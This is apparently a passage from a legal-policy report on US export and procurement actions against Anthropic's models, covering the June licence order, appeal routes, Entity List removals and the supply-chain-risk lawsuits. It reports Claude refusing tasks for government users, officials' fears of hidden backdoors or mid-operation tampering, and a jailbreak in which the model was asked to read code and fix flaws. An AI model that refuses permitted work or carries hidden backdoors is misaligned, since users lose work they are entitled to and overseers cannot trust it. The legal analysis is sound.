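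Whoever sets a pass mark would also have to specify what testers count. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of attempts, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. An attacker who tries 100 times then has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. The same filter could pass a test that counts blocked requests and fail one that counts successful attackers. Anthropic's monitoring and the limited value of what gets through would lower the risk, but whoever sets the pass mark would have to decide how much to allow for them.

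Anthropic has since proposed a way to grade jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low for added capability. It might score high for ease of use, since it essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. The proposal gives developers and officials a common vocabulary, but it does not bind the government or settle who assigns the scores.

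Anthropic had to make promises as well as repair the filter to get the models back. According to Baran, Lutnick relied in his June 30 letter on Anthropic's promises to detect and report security risks, to disclose malicious activity involving either model, and to work with the government on release procedures for current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises. Promises about future models have little to do with a flaw in Fable 5. A written standard for lifting the order would have shown whether the government could require them. Without one, Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to agree to them.

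Lutnick also did not concede that the June 12 order had been a mistake. An updated risk evaluation is consistent with the models having been dangerous on June 12 and safer on June 30. Anthropic maintained publicly that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work, but while it worked on the fix, it had no official forum where it could get the finding of danger corrected.

### The legal grounds for the order

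*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second, 15 CFR 744.22(b), part of the Export Administration Regulations, lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company that it needs a licence for a specific export when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries.

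The four House members asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process that they understood section 4817 to require before officials control an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said BIS does not necessarily follow the same process for is-informed letters as for licence applications. That explanation concerns letters in general and does not address whether section 4817 imposes a separate requirement.

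Section 744.22 is a difficult basis for the order because the rule concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the order applied to foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented. The government could answer that diversion often runs through third countries, so a user in Norway might pass the results to Russia. This would justify controls beyond the listed countries, but it is a weaker reason for cutting off every foreigner, including Anthropic's own staff.

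### Models as technology and access as export

Even if both provisions allowed a broad order, the government still had to show that export law controls AI models and that using one remotely is an export.

The 2018 Act defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, software or other technology. The plans for a missile part clearly qualify. The June 12 letter did not identify any controlled item that people need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to make or use. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A January 2025 Biden administration rule would have controlled some model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

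Rozenshtein considers the weights the best fit for export law, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would affect the company's foreign employees rather than ordinary users. Such a control might even exclude researchers needed to repair the flaw. He also suggests that some outputs could count as technology, since instructions for a cyberattack might be information necessary to use controlled hacking tools. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that Lutnick's letter named the models and not their outputs, and that outputs a model has not yet written are at most "potential access" to technology.

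The government's own past statements about remote access counted against it. An export normally means sending an item out of the country. A "deemed export" occurs when someone releases technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. When a Canadian engineer in Seattle asks Fable 5 to check a program, her request goes to a server, which sends back text. She never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

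In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as a release, because such access does not reveal the technology.

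The government's best reply may be that access to a model can transfer something valuable even when the weights don't move, because it allows distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. The risk of distillation would also better support limits on high-volume use than a ban that covers even a single question from a foreigner.

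Congress has been considering whether to give BIS the authority it lacks over remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access alongside exports. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, notes that BIS did not consider cloud services to be exports at the time. The senators behind a companion bill said that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access (Sen. McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

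Critics of the June order infer from the pending Remote Access Security Act that Commerce lacked the power it used. The inference is limited because courts usually give little weight to unenacted bills, and legislators sometimes confirm powers that an agency already has. The bill also has a different main target from the order. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes it as a way to stop Chinese users from renting advanced American chips through the cloud, and argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Passing the bill might therefore not settle the status of chatbot subscriptions. The bureau's own opinions are stronger evidence against the order because they interpret the law that Lutnick was applying.

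As a more orderly alternative, Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS had identified the technical features that worried it, it could publish a control in 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the regular export list. Other developers could then see whether their models came close to being covered.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

A customer brought the only known challenge to the order, and Anthropic was not a party to the case. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada that had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington (No. 1:26-cv-02225). It asked the judge to cancel the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

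MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion mainly argued, however, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. This mattered because the export statute bars ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act but leaves room for claims that an agency lacked statutory authority.

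Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its outputs were "informational materials", which the emergency-powers law protects from certain controls. The export statute includes most of that protection (50 U.S.C. 4813(b)), so the argument could have applied to the June order itself.

The court never decided any of this, because Legion dropped the suit once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

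Commerce therefore kept its reading of the law, and Kessler made clear in July that BIS might use it again. According to S&P Global, he told the House committee that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer bypassed the process in Executive Order 14409, and that companies now knew this. He spoke after officials had cleared GPT-5.6, so his remark does not show what anyone told OpenAI in June. A developer that receives a "voluntary" request today could still cite the remark as evidence that refusing carries a penalty.

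## Appeals and removal requests under United States export controls

Anthropic got the June order lifted by negotiating, but the export rules also contain formal procedures for questioning a control. A company can ask BIS to classify a product. It can also apply for a licence, appeal if the licence is refused, and appeal other BIS decisions to the official who runs the bureau. A foreign company can ask to be removed from the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign parties. Anyone exporting certain American goods and technology to a party on the list needs a licence.

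BIS's Export Administration Regulations govern licences in *Part 750* and appeals in *Part 756*. They also include the rules on classification and the Entity List.

| Route | Who decides | Time limit | What the applicant learns | Does the restriction continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification request | BIS | Answer within 14 days | The item's export category | Yes |
| Licence application | BIS, with other departments | 90 days, with pauses | Reasons for an intended refusal, as far as security allows | Yes, until BIS grants a licence |
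| Part 756 appeal | The Under Secretary who heads BIS | 45 days to file; decision in "a reasonable time" | Written reasons, but no right to the evidence | Yes, unless the Under Secretary grants a stay |
| Entity List removal request | A committee of four or five departments | 30 days, after a BIS review with no deadline | The decision in writing, but no right to the evidence | Yes |

### Classification requests and licences

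A classification request is mainly useful before a dispute starts. The exporter describes the item and proposes a category, and BIS replies with the correct one. In January 2025, BIS added a provision that lets developers ask it to confirm that an AI model falls outside the control on advanced model weights because training it took less computation than would be needed to match the most capable published model. That control comes from the Biden administration rule that the Trump administration said it would rescind. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS had not formally rescinded the rule by mid-2026 but was not enforcing it.

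A classification would not have helped Anthropic in June. BIS can send an is-informed letter about any item subject to the export regulations, whatever its category, and a classification does not determine whether the item is subject to them. A developer that wants to know whether remote use of its model counts as an export would do better to request an advisory opinion, which BIS must answer within 30 days. BIS used such opinions to state its position on cloud software. BIS does not have to grant a licence, even if it has advised that one is likely.

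A developer whose model is restricted would ordinarily apply for a licence. BIS has nine days from registering the application to ask for missing information, make a decision or send it to other departments, which then have 30 days to make a recommendation. A department that wants a refusal must give its reasons and cite the law it relies on. BIS treats a department that misses the deadline as having no objection. Departments that disagree can take the dispute through three interagency bodies and then to the president. The 90-day limit covers the whole process but excludes some periods, such as when the applicant is answering questions or negotiating conditions.

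If BIS intends to refuse an application, it must notify the applicant within five days of that decision. The notice must state the legal basis, any changes that would lead BIS to reconsider, and the name of an official who can discuss the case. It must also give the specific considerations behind the decision, to the extent that national security and foreign policy allow. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the refusal becomes final on the 45th day, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal.

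A developer gets this statement only after it applies for a licence and the departments review the application. If BIS took 90 days to decide, the refusal might not become final until about day 140, and the developer could not lawfully serve foreign users in the meantime.

Licences also suit public chatbots poorly, because each licence covers only the items, uses and parties described in the application. Unlike a chip maker shipping to a known factory, a chatbot's developer cannot name everyone who might open an account.

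### Whether Part 756 covers an is-informed letter

Part 756 allows an appeal by "any person directly and adversely affected" by an administrative action by BIS. It excludes new regulations, most enforcement penalties, decisions on requests to leave the Entity List and two similar lists, and decisions about one licence exception. Is-informed letters are not among the exclusions, so the recipient of an ordinary one should be able to appeal. A customer that lost access might also qualify, since the right is not limited to the addressee.

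The June letter to Anthropic is a harder case because Lutnick signed it himself, and the government could argue that an action by the Secretary of Commerce is not one "taken by BIS". It could also argue that Part 756 covers actions under the export regulations, whereas Lutnick also relied directly on the 2018 statute. Anthropic could have answered that he also invoked section 744.22(b), which gives BIS the power to send such letters. Anthropic's reading seems better, since otherwise the government could avoid an appeal by having a more senior official sign.

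An appeal would still have gone to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who later defended the order before Congress. He would have had to decide whether to overrule his own superior. He could have delegated the case to another BIS official, but Part 756 does not provide for anyone outside the department to decide an appeal.

Anthropic would have had until July 27, 45 days after the date on the letter, to file a full written statement. It could have requested an informal hearing, which the Under Secretary may refuse. He may rely on any relevant document available to BIS, and the rule does not require him to show it to the appellant. He must give written reasons for his decision, which is final.

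The only time limit for deciding an appeal is "a reasonable time", so nobody can say how long one by Anthropic would have taken. A case under a related procedure gives a rough idea. PolicyRisk's *Belgium Man Loses Long-Ended Export Ban Appeal* (2026) describes a challenge to a temporary denial order, which bars someone from exporting for a limited period. The appellants filed on February 11, 2026, and the department issued its final decision 104 days later, on May 26. At that pace, if Anthropic had appealed the day after receiving the letter, it would have had an answer in late September, whereas the restriction lasted only 18 days.

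A developer in this position would therefore need a stay more than a quick ruling. It can ask the Under Secretary for a stay, but Part 756 sets no standard for granting one and no deadline for deciding the request.

The denial-order case should also worry a developer that wants its name cleared. The order had already lapsed, so the department dismissed the appeal as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute. It also refused the appellants' requests for documents and a public correction. An Under Secretary could dismiss an appeal against an is-informed letter on the same ground if the developer repaired its model and got the licence requirement withdrawn while the appeal was pending.

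### The exemption from ordinary court review

A company that loses an agency appeal would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section on export controls, 50 U.S.C. 4821(a), largely prevents this. With exceptions concerning penalties, it exempts "the functions exercised" under the export statute from the Act's requirements for public comment and formal hearings and from its provisions on judicial review. A judge therefore cannot apply arbitrary-and-capricious review to an is-informed letter, a licence refusal or an Entity List decision.

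Congress first adopted this exemption in 1949. According to *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991), a recommendation by ACUS, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, Congress justified the exemption on the grounds that export controls were a temporary extension of wartime measures and were closely tied to foreign policy and national security. By 1991 the controls had lasted more than 40 years, and exporters often could not find out why Commerce had turned them down. ACUS recommended repeal because the Administrative Procedure Act already makes allowances for military and foreign affairs, and other trade statutes had operated under it. Congress kept the exemption when it rewrote the law in 2018.

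A company can still bring an ultra vires claim, but such claims rarely succeed. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, Katsas (2022), writing for the D.C. Circuit, repeated an earlier description of them as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a long, desperate throw at the end of an American football game.

Changji is a cotton-spinning mill in Xinjiang owned by Esquel, a Hong Kong shirtmaker. BIS put the mill on the Entity List in July 2020 for allegedly using forced labour by Muslim minorities. Esquel's *Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2021) denied the allegation and said the company had received no warning and seen no evidence. Outside auditors had interviewed workers at the mill and found no forced labour. Esquel had offered further audits and unannounced visits by American officials, and had been asking BIS for clarification since September 2020.

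The appeal was about whether Commerce had the power to list a company for human rights abuses, so none of that evidence mattered. The statute's instruction to keep a list refers to weapons proliferation, terrorism, threatening military programs and attacks on critical infrastructure. Human rights appear in a different paragraph, on the general aims of export control. Esquel argued that Congress had therefore left human rights out of the grounds for listing.

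That is a respectable reading of the text, but Esquel had to show much more. An agency acts ultra vires only if it plainly exceeds its powers and violates a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". Katsas found no such prohibition. Another provision lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the statute, if no law forbids it. Katsas thought that listing human rights violators fitted comfortably within that provision. He gave the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign affairs.

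A developer challenging an order like the one in June would face the same obstacles:

- The court declined to examine whether the facts supported the listing. A developer could not win by proving that its model was no more dangerous than its competitors'.
- Katsas doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations can support an ultra vires claim at all. The complaint that section 744.22 covers only certain countries is an argument about a regulation.
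- Esquel cited a pending bill that would have added human rights abuses to the grounds for listing, and Katsas was not persuaded. The Remote Access Security Act would probably help a developer no more.

The developer's best remaining argument would be that the statute does not cover remote use of a model. Changji's case did not raise that question, since nobody disputed that the restricted shipments were exports. The government would rely on the same catch-all provision, and the developer would have to persuade the court that Commerce's interpretation was obviously wrong, not merely weak.

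### Constitutional claims that remain

Esquel also claimed a violation of due process, but it did not rely on that claim in seeking an injunction, so the D.C. Circuit did not decide it. Section 4821 does not mention constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that Congress must speak clearly if it wants to bar such claims, and it let a dismissed CIA employee pursue them even though the law left dismissals to the director's discretion. A developer should therefore be able to argue that it received too little notice or no fair chance to respond. It could also raise a free-speech claim, as programmers who wrote encryption software did in the 1990s.

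An American developer would be better placed to claim due-process rights than a foreign company, because courts generally extend those rights to foreign companies only if they have property or a substantial presence in the United States. Even an American developer might have to argue without seeing the main evidence, because Part 756 of the Export Administration Regulations allows the government to submit classified material to a reviewing court privately. The rule does not provide for an unclassified summary or for access by lawyers with security clearances.

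### Getting off the Entity List

The main Entity List procedure does not target American developers. When BIS (2008) broadened the grounds for listing and created the removal procedure, it said it would not use the new power against US persons. American developers encounter the list through their foreign customers and partners, while foreign developers can be listed themselves. A suspended rule would extend the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties and let those companies request an exclusion. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed that rule until January 10, 2027.

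Any company on the Entity List may write to the End-User Review Committee to request removal. The committee includes the Departments of Commerce, State, War, Energy and sometimes Treasury. BIS's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) states that a majority can add a company but removal must be unanimous, so one department can block it. BIS lets a dissatisfied department take the matter to a higher committee but gives the company no such right.

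The committee has 30 days to vote on a removal request, but that period starts only after BIS has done its own review, and members can postpone the vote by unanimous agreement. A company cannot appeal the decision under Part 756, which excludes decisions on removal. Part 756 does not seem to cover the original listing either, because BIS adds a company by amending a regulation, and such amendments are also excluded.

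Removals have been rare recently. By Miller & Chevalier's count, BIS added 143 entities in 2025 and removed one. It made no additions or removals in the first half of 2026. Earlier, a single rule in October 2024 added 26 entities and removed two, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. These figures do not show how often removal requests succeed, because BIS publishes changes to the list but not the requests it refuses.

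In 2025, BIS removed Arrow China Electronics Trading, a unit of an American electronics distributor, from the list about a month after adding it. The company had clarified its relationship to several other names on the list, and all of the parties had committed to stronger export compliance. The removal took effect on the same day as the suspension of the rule on affiliates, which followed trade talks with China. The official notice does not connect the two, and an outsider would find it hard to tell how much each consideration mattered.

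A listed company can win removal by changing its conduct, even when the original accusation was serious. In February 2024, BIS listed Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, for supplying technology that Egypt used for censorship and surveillance. BIS removed it that October after the company reformed its business and began leaving countries where governments might misuse its products. Other removal notices give less detail. In one, BIS said only that the committee had approved the listed person's request, so future applicants cannot learn from it what works.

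Esquel came close to a negotiated removal. On July 31, 2021, 25 days after the company first sued, the committee agreed to take Changji off the list subject to conditions. The South China Morning Post's *Nike's former supplier Esquel Group scores a rare win* reported that the two sides were still discussing the conditions. The timing suggests that even a legally weak suit can get officials' attention. But according to Esquel Group (2021), the government would not give a concrete timeline for completing the removal, and the company went back to court on August 27. Changji was still on the list when it lost its appeal the following July. A conditional offer to lift a restriction is much less useful when the government has no deadline for settling the conditions or checking that the company has met them.

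### Zhipu

The clearest AI example is Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models. Commerce listed it on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration (TechCentral, *US blacklists Tencent-backed AI start-up*, 2025). BIS said Zhipu's AI research was advancing China's military modernization. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and that the company already had all the core technology it needed (Zhang, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*, 2025).

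Zhipu was still on the Entity List at the end of June 2026, since BIS had removed nobody in the preceding six months, and no later removal is known. HKEX's *Change of Company English Name* (2026), a stock exchange notice, records that the Hong Kong-listed company became Z.AI Co., Ltd. in July. A new name does not take a company off the Entity List, but suppliers may miss the entry more easily.

Unlike the June order against Anthropic, the restriction on Zhipu limits the American chips, software and other items that the company can obtain, but does not stop it from offering its models. Zhipu went public in Hong Kong in 2026. Its shares rose by as much as 48% on the first trading day after the Anthropic order, NDTV reported, after banks predicted that it would benefit from the limits on American models.

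It is not publicly known whether Zhipu has asked for removal. To succeed, it would need to disprove or end its role in China's military development, and then convince every department on the committee, including the Pentagon.

### The case for keeping decisions discretionary

Export controls often depend on intelligence about who is buying an item and for whom. A detailed explanation of a decision could reveal an informant, or show a smuggling network which of its front companies officials have found. The government also has to predict what a buyer will do, and it may need to act before it could prove its suspicions in court. The rule that the committee must vote unanimously to remove a company reflects similar caution, because the committee can relist a company it removed by mistake but cannot recover the chips shipped in the meantime.

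The number of licensing decisions is another reason to avoid elaborate procedures. Even ACUS, which wanted court review, thought these decisions should remain informal because there were so many and exporters needed quick answers. It also accepted that Commerce must sometimes stop exports without warning to prevent an imminent violation.

Officials also use the controls in diplomacy, so they need discretion over whether to impose them. Reuters' *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026) reported that the interagency committee had approved the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for the Entity List in 2025. The administration had not published the listings because it wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. It could not have held them back if it had been required to list every company that met the criteria.

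If officials can leave a company off the list to protect trade talks, they can also keep a harmless one on it to use in negotiations. Miller & Chevalier sees export controls increasingly being used for foreign policy rather than mainly for national security. When officials keep a restriction for bargaining, a company can't get it lifted by changing its model or compliance program.

ACUS tried to preserve most of Commerce's discretion while making mistakes easier to catch. It proposed letting an exporter's lawyer see classified evidence under a protective order where appropriate. If the evidence stayed secret, the Secretary or a delegate would have to review it personally and certify that it supported the refusal. When Commerce suspended a licence because of one exporter's circumstances, the exporter would get a prompt formal hearing afterwards. Officials could still have stopped an export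 the same day. The reasoning behind these proposals applies to an is-informed letter to a single AI developer at least as well as to the licence suspensions ACUS had in mind.

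## Anthropic's lawsuits over its supply-chain-risk designation

Unlike export law, procurement law allows most disputes to go to court. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, 2026, days after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled one version of the designation unlawful, but on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other 2–1.

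### The contract dispute

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms. They permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

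On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk unless it accepted the term within three days. He also raised the possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred anyone doing business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal findings on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day.

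### The two statutes

Hegseth used two procurement statutes for the designation. Congress wrote 10 U.S.C. 3252 because it feared in 2010 that a globalized technology industry left military networks open to attack through their suppliers. It enacted 41 U.S.C. 4713 as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. An analysis in Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, in September 2025.

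| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious additions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious additions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| What the supplier loses | Work on the Pentagon's national-security systems | Contracts and subcontracts with the agency that acts |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus the kinds of exclusion the agency may use |
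| Notice to the supplier | None required beforehand | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless urgency justifies a delay |
| Where to sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

Under section 4713, a supplier normally has 30 days to respond to a proposed exclusion before the agency head decides. The agency must share the basis for the exclusion only as far as national security and law enforcement allow. If the agency head finds that an urgent national-security interest requires immediate action, the agency can exclude the supplier first and notify it afterwards. In court, the government may show classified evidence to the judges alone.

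Section 3252 gives the supplier no opportunity to respond. Lin supposed that Congress omitted this step because it expected most targets to be foreign adversaries without due-process rights. The statute relies on internal checks instead. The Secretary must consult procurement officials and tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The Secretary may withhold the reasons for an exclusion, and if he does, the supplier cannot challenge the exclusion in a bid protest, the usual way to dispute a procurement decision. In Anthropic's case, the government filed its entire administrative record on Lin's public docket, so secrecy was not an obstacle.

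Anthropic needed two lawsuits because Congress required challenges under section 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit and barred other courts from hearing them. *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, a guide for contractors by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in California, together with the president's order and Hegseth's post. This division favored the government, because Anthropic had to win both cases to become eligible for Pentagon work again.

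### The March injunction

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued. It stopped the government from carrying out the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. The Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could change suppliers by lawful means.

The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. A&O Shearman warned contractors that they still had to comply with the section 4713 exclusion because the injunction did not cover it.

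### The California ruling on prior process

In her August ruling, Lin first applied the stigma-plus test to decide whether Anthropic had a protected liberty interest. She found that the company's official designation under a statute about adversaries had damaged its reputation, and that the president had added to the damage by claiming the company was endangering American lives. Anthropic had also lost its right to compete for federal work and to do business with defense contractors.

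The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her injunction blocked the restrictions. The government also argued that some agencies had not yet complied with the president's order. Lin considered what the order told agencies to do, regardless of how quickly they complied. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

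Lin did not decide whether Anthropic also had a property interest in its existing contracts. Her ruling is therefore less useful to a developer that receives a private is-informed letter.

She then considered the risk of a mistake. The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of Anthropic's limits. He also described Claude as a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and feared that it could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data.

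Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and the head of its government business. They said that a deployed Claude model does not change by itself and that Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see the Pentagon's prompts. To change the model's behavior, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before installing. The government offered no contrary evidence and stopped defending the claim about interference during an operation. Michael could have checked that claim with Amodei before writing his memo, since he was already emailing him about contract language.

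The government still argued that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. Lin observed that the government had not shown why its own testing would miss such a flaw. Her conclusion depended on how little evidence the government had presented. If the Pentagon had produced evidence that a supplier could get a planted flaw past government testing, the argument about opaque models would have been much stronger.

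Lin accepted that a real emergency can justify acting first, but the Pentagon had cited national security only in general terms. An emergency was also harder to believe because Trump and Hegseth had both allowed the military to keep using Claude for up to six months.

The Pentagon also argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or sue afterwards. Lin held that a later remedy was not enough unless there was a strong reason for not providing one beforehand. Complying with section 3252 would not have excused the Pentagon either, because the Constitution can require steps that a statute omits. However, she wrote that officials could lawfully make many section 3252 designations without prior notice, because they face a real emergency or the target is a foreign company without due-process rights.

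### The definition, the skipped steps and the reasons

Anthropic also won under the Administrative Procedure Act. Michael had written that Anthropic's contract terms amounted to an "operational veto" and therefore met the definition of a supply-chain risk. Lin read section 3252 as covering hidden sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She reasoned that the statute would place no real limit on the Secretary if a supplier became a potential adversary by insisting on a contract term.

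The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them, and his letters to Congress did not discuss them. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the disputed contract at the time, instead of the under secretary for intelligence. The government called these errors harmless, but Lin disagreed because Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information.

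She found the official reasons hard to believe. Michael dated his memo March 2, the first business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed it, Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. On March 17, Michael swore in a declaration that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, covered only the danger from model updates.

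Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing the government in public. She relied heavily on the posts in which Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's politics and "arrogance", and on complaints in Michael's memo about Anthropic's statements to the press.

The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department described narrower restrictions, which let contractors use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon and, under a general licence, even to write software for a military system. Companies reading Hegseth's post in February could not have known this. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers contacted it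 with worries about the restrictions, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to have the designation set aside and to a permanent injunction. Setting aside the designation alone would not have stopped agencies from following the president's separate order. She refused the government's request for a seven-day pause because the government had followed her March injunction for five months without identifying any harm. The Pentagon could still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

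### The D.C. Circuit case

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay on March 11, presenting evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. It also argued that requiring Claude for six more months contradicted forbidding other contractors to use it for Pentagon work. On April 8, the judges refused the stay, putting the military's wartime AI supply ahead of one company's finances, but agreed to hear the case quickly.

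If judges always weighed the interests this way, a developer would have trouble winning a stay, because its losses are usually financial and fall only on itself. Judges might weigh an order against a public model differently, because a hospital or a software company could also lose a service it depended on, and suspending the order would not require the court to choose the military's suppliers.

At the May 19 hearing, the government argued that the military could not rely on a company that might withdraw its product over "ideological" views. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that the Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude if the model did not meet its needs. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) noted that the administration was meanwhile trying to adopt Anthropic's Mythos model for cyber defense. The headline of Bloomberg's *Appeals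 Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) suggests that the judges were not receptive to Anthropic's case.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in September. He cited Claude's refusals of tasks for government users and a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. He concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to prevent uses the Pentagon considered authorized (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

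Lin had seen much less danger in similar incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the military operation while talking to another supplier, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

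Differences in the statutes' wording explain part of the disagreement. Section 4713's broader wording more easily covers a supplier that openly trains its model to refuse military tasks, although calling this manipulation still stretches a law about supply-chain security. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought section 4713 did not authorize the exclusion.

The judges also disagreed about retaliation. In California, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove it would have acted anyway. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his reasoning, which relied on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still awarded it a contract worth up to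 $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon acted against the company only after Anthropic refused the contract term. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults.

This chronology is persuasive evidence that the contract mattered, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth did more than end the contract. Lin's account explains this better, especially the ban on private dealings with military contractors. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion under section 4713, which made the government's position easier to defend.

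### Notice before or after the exclusion

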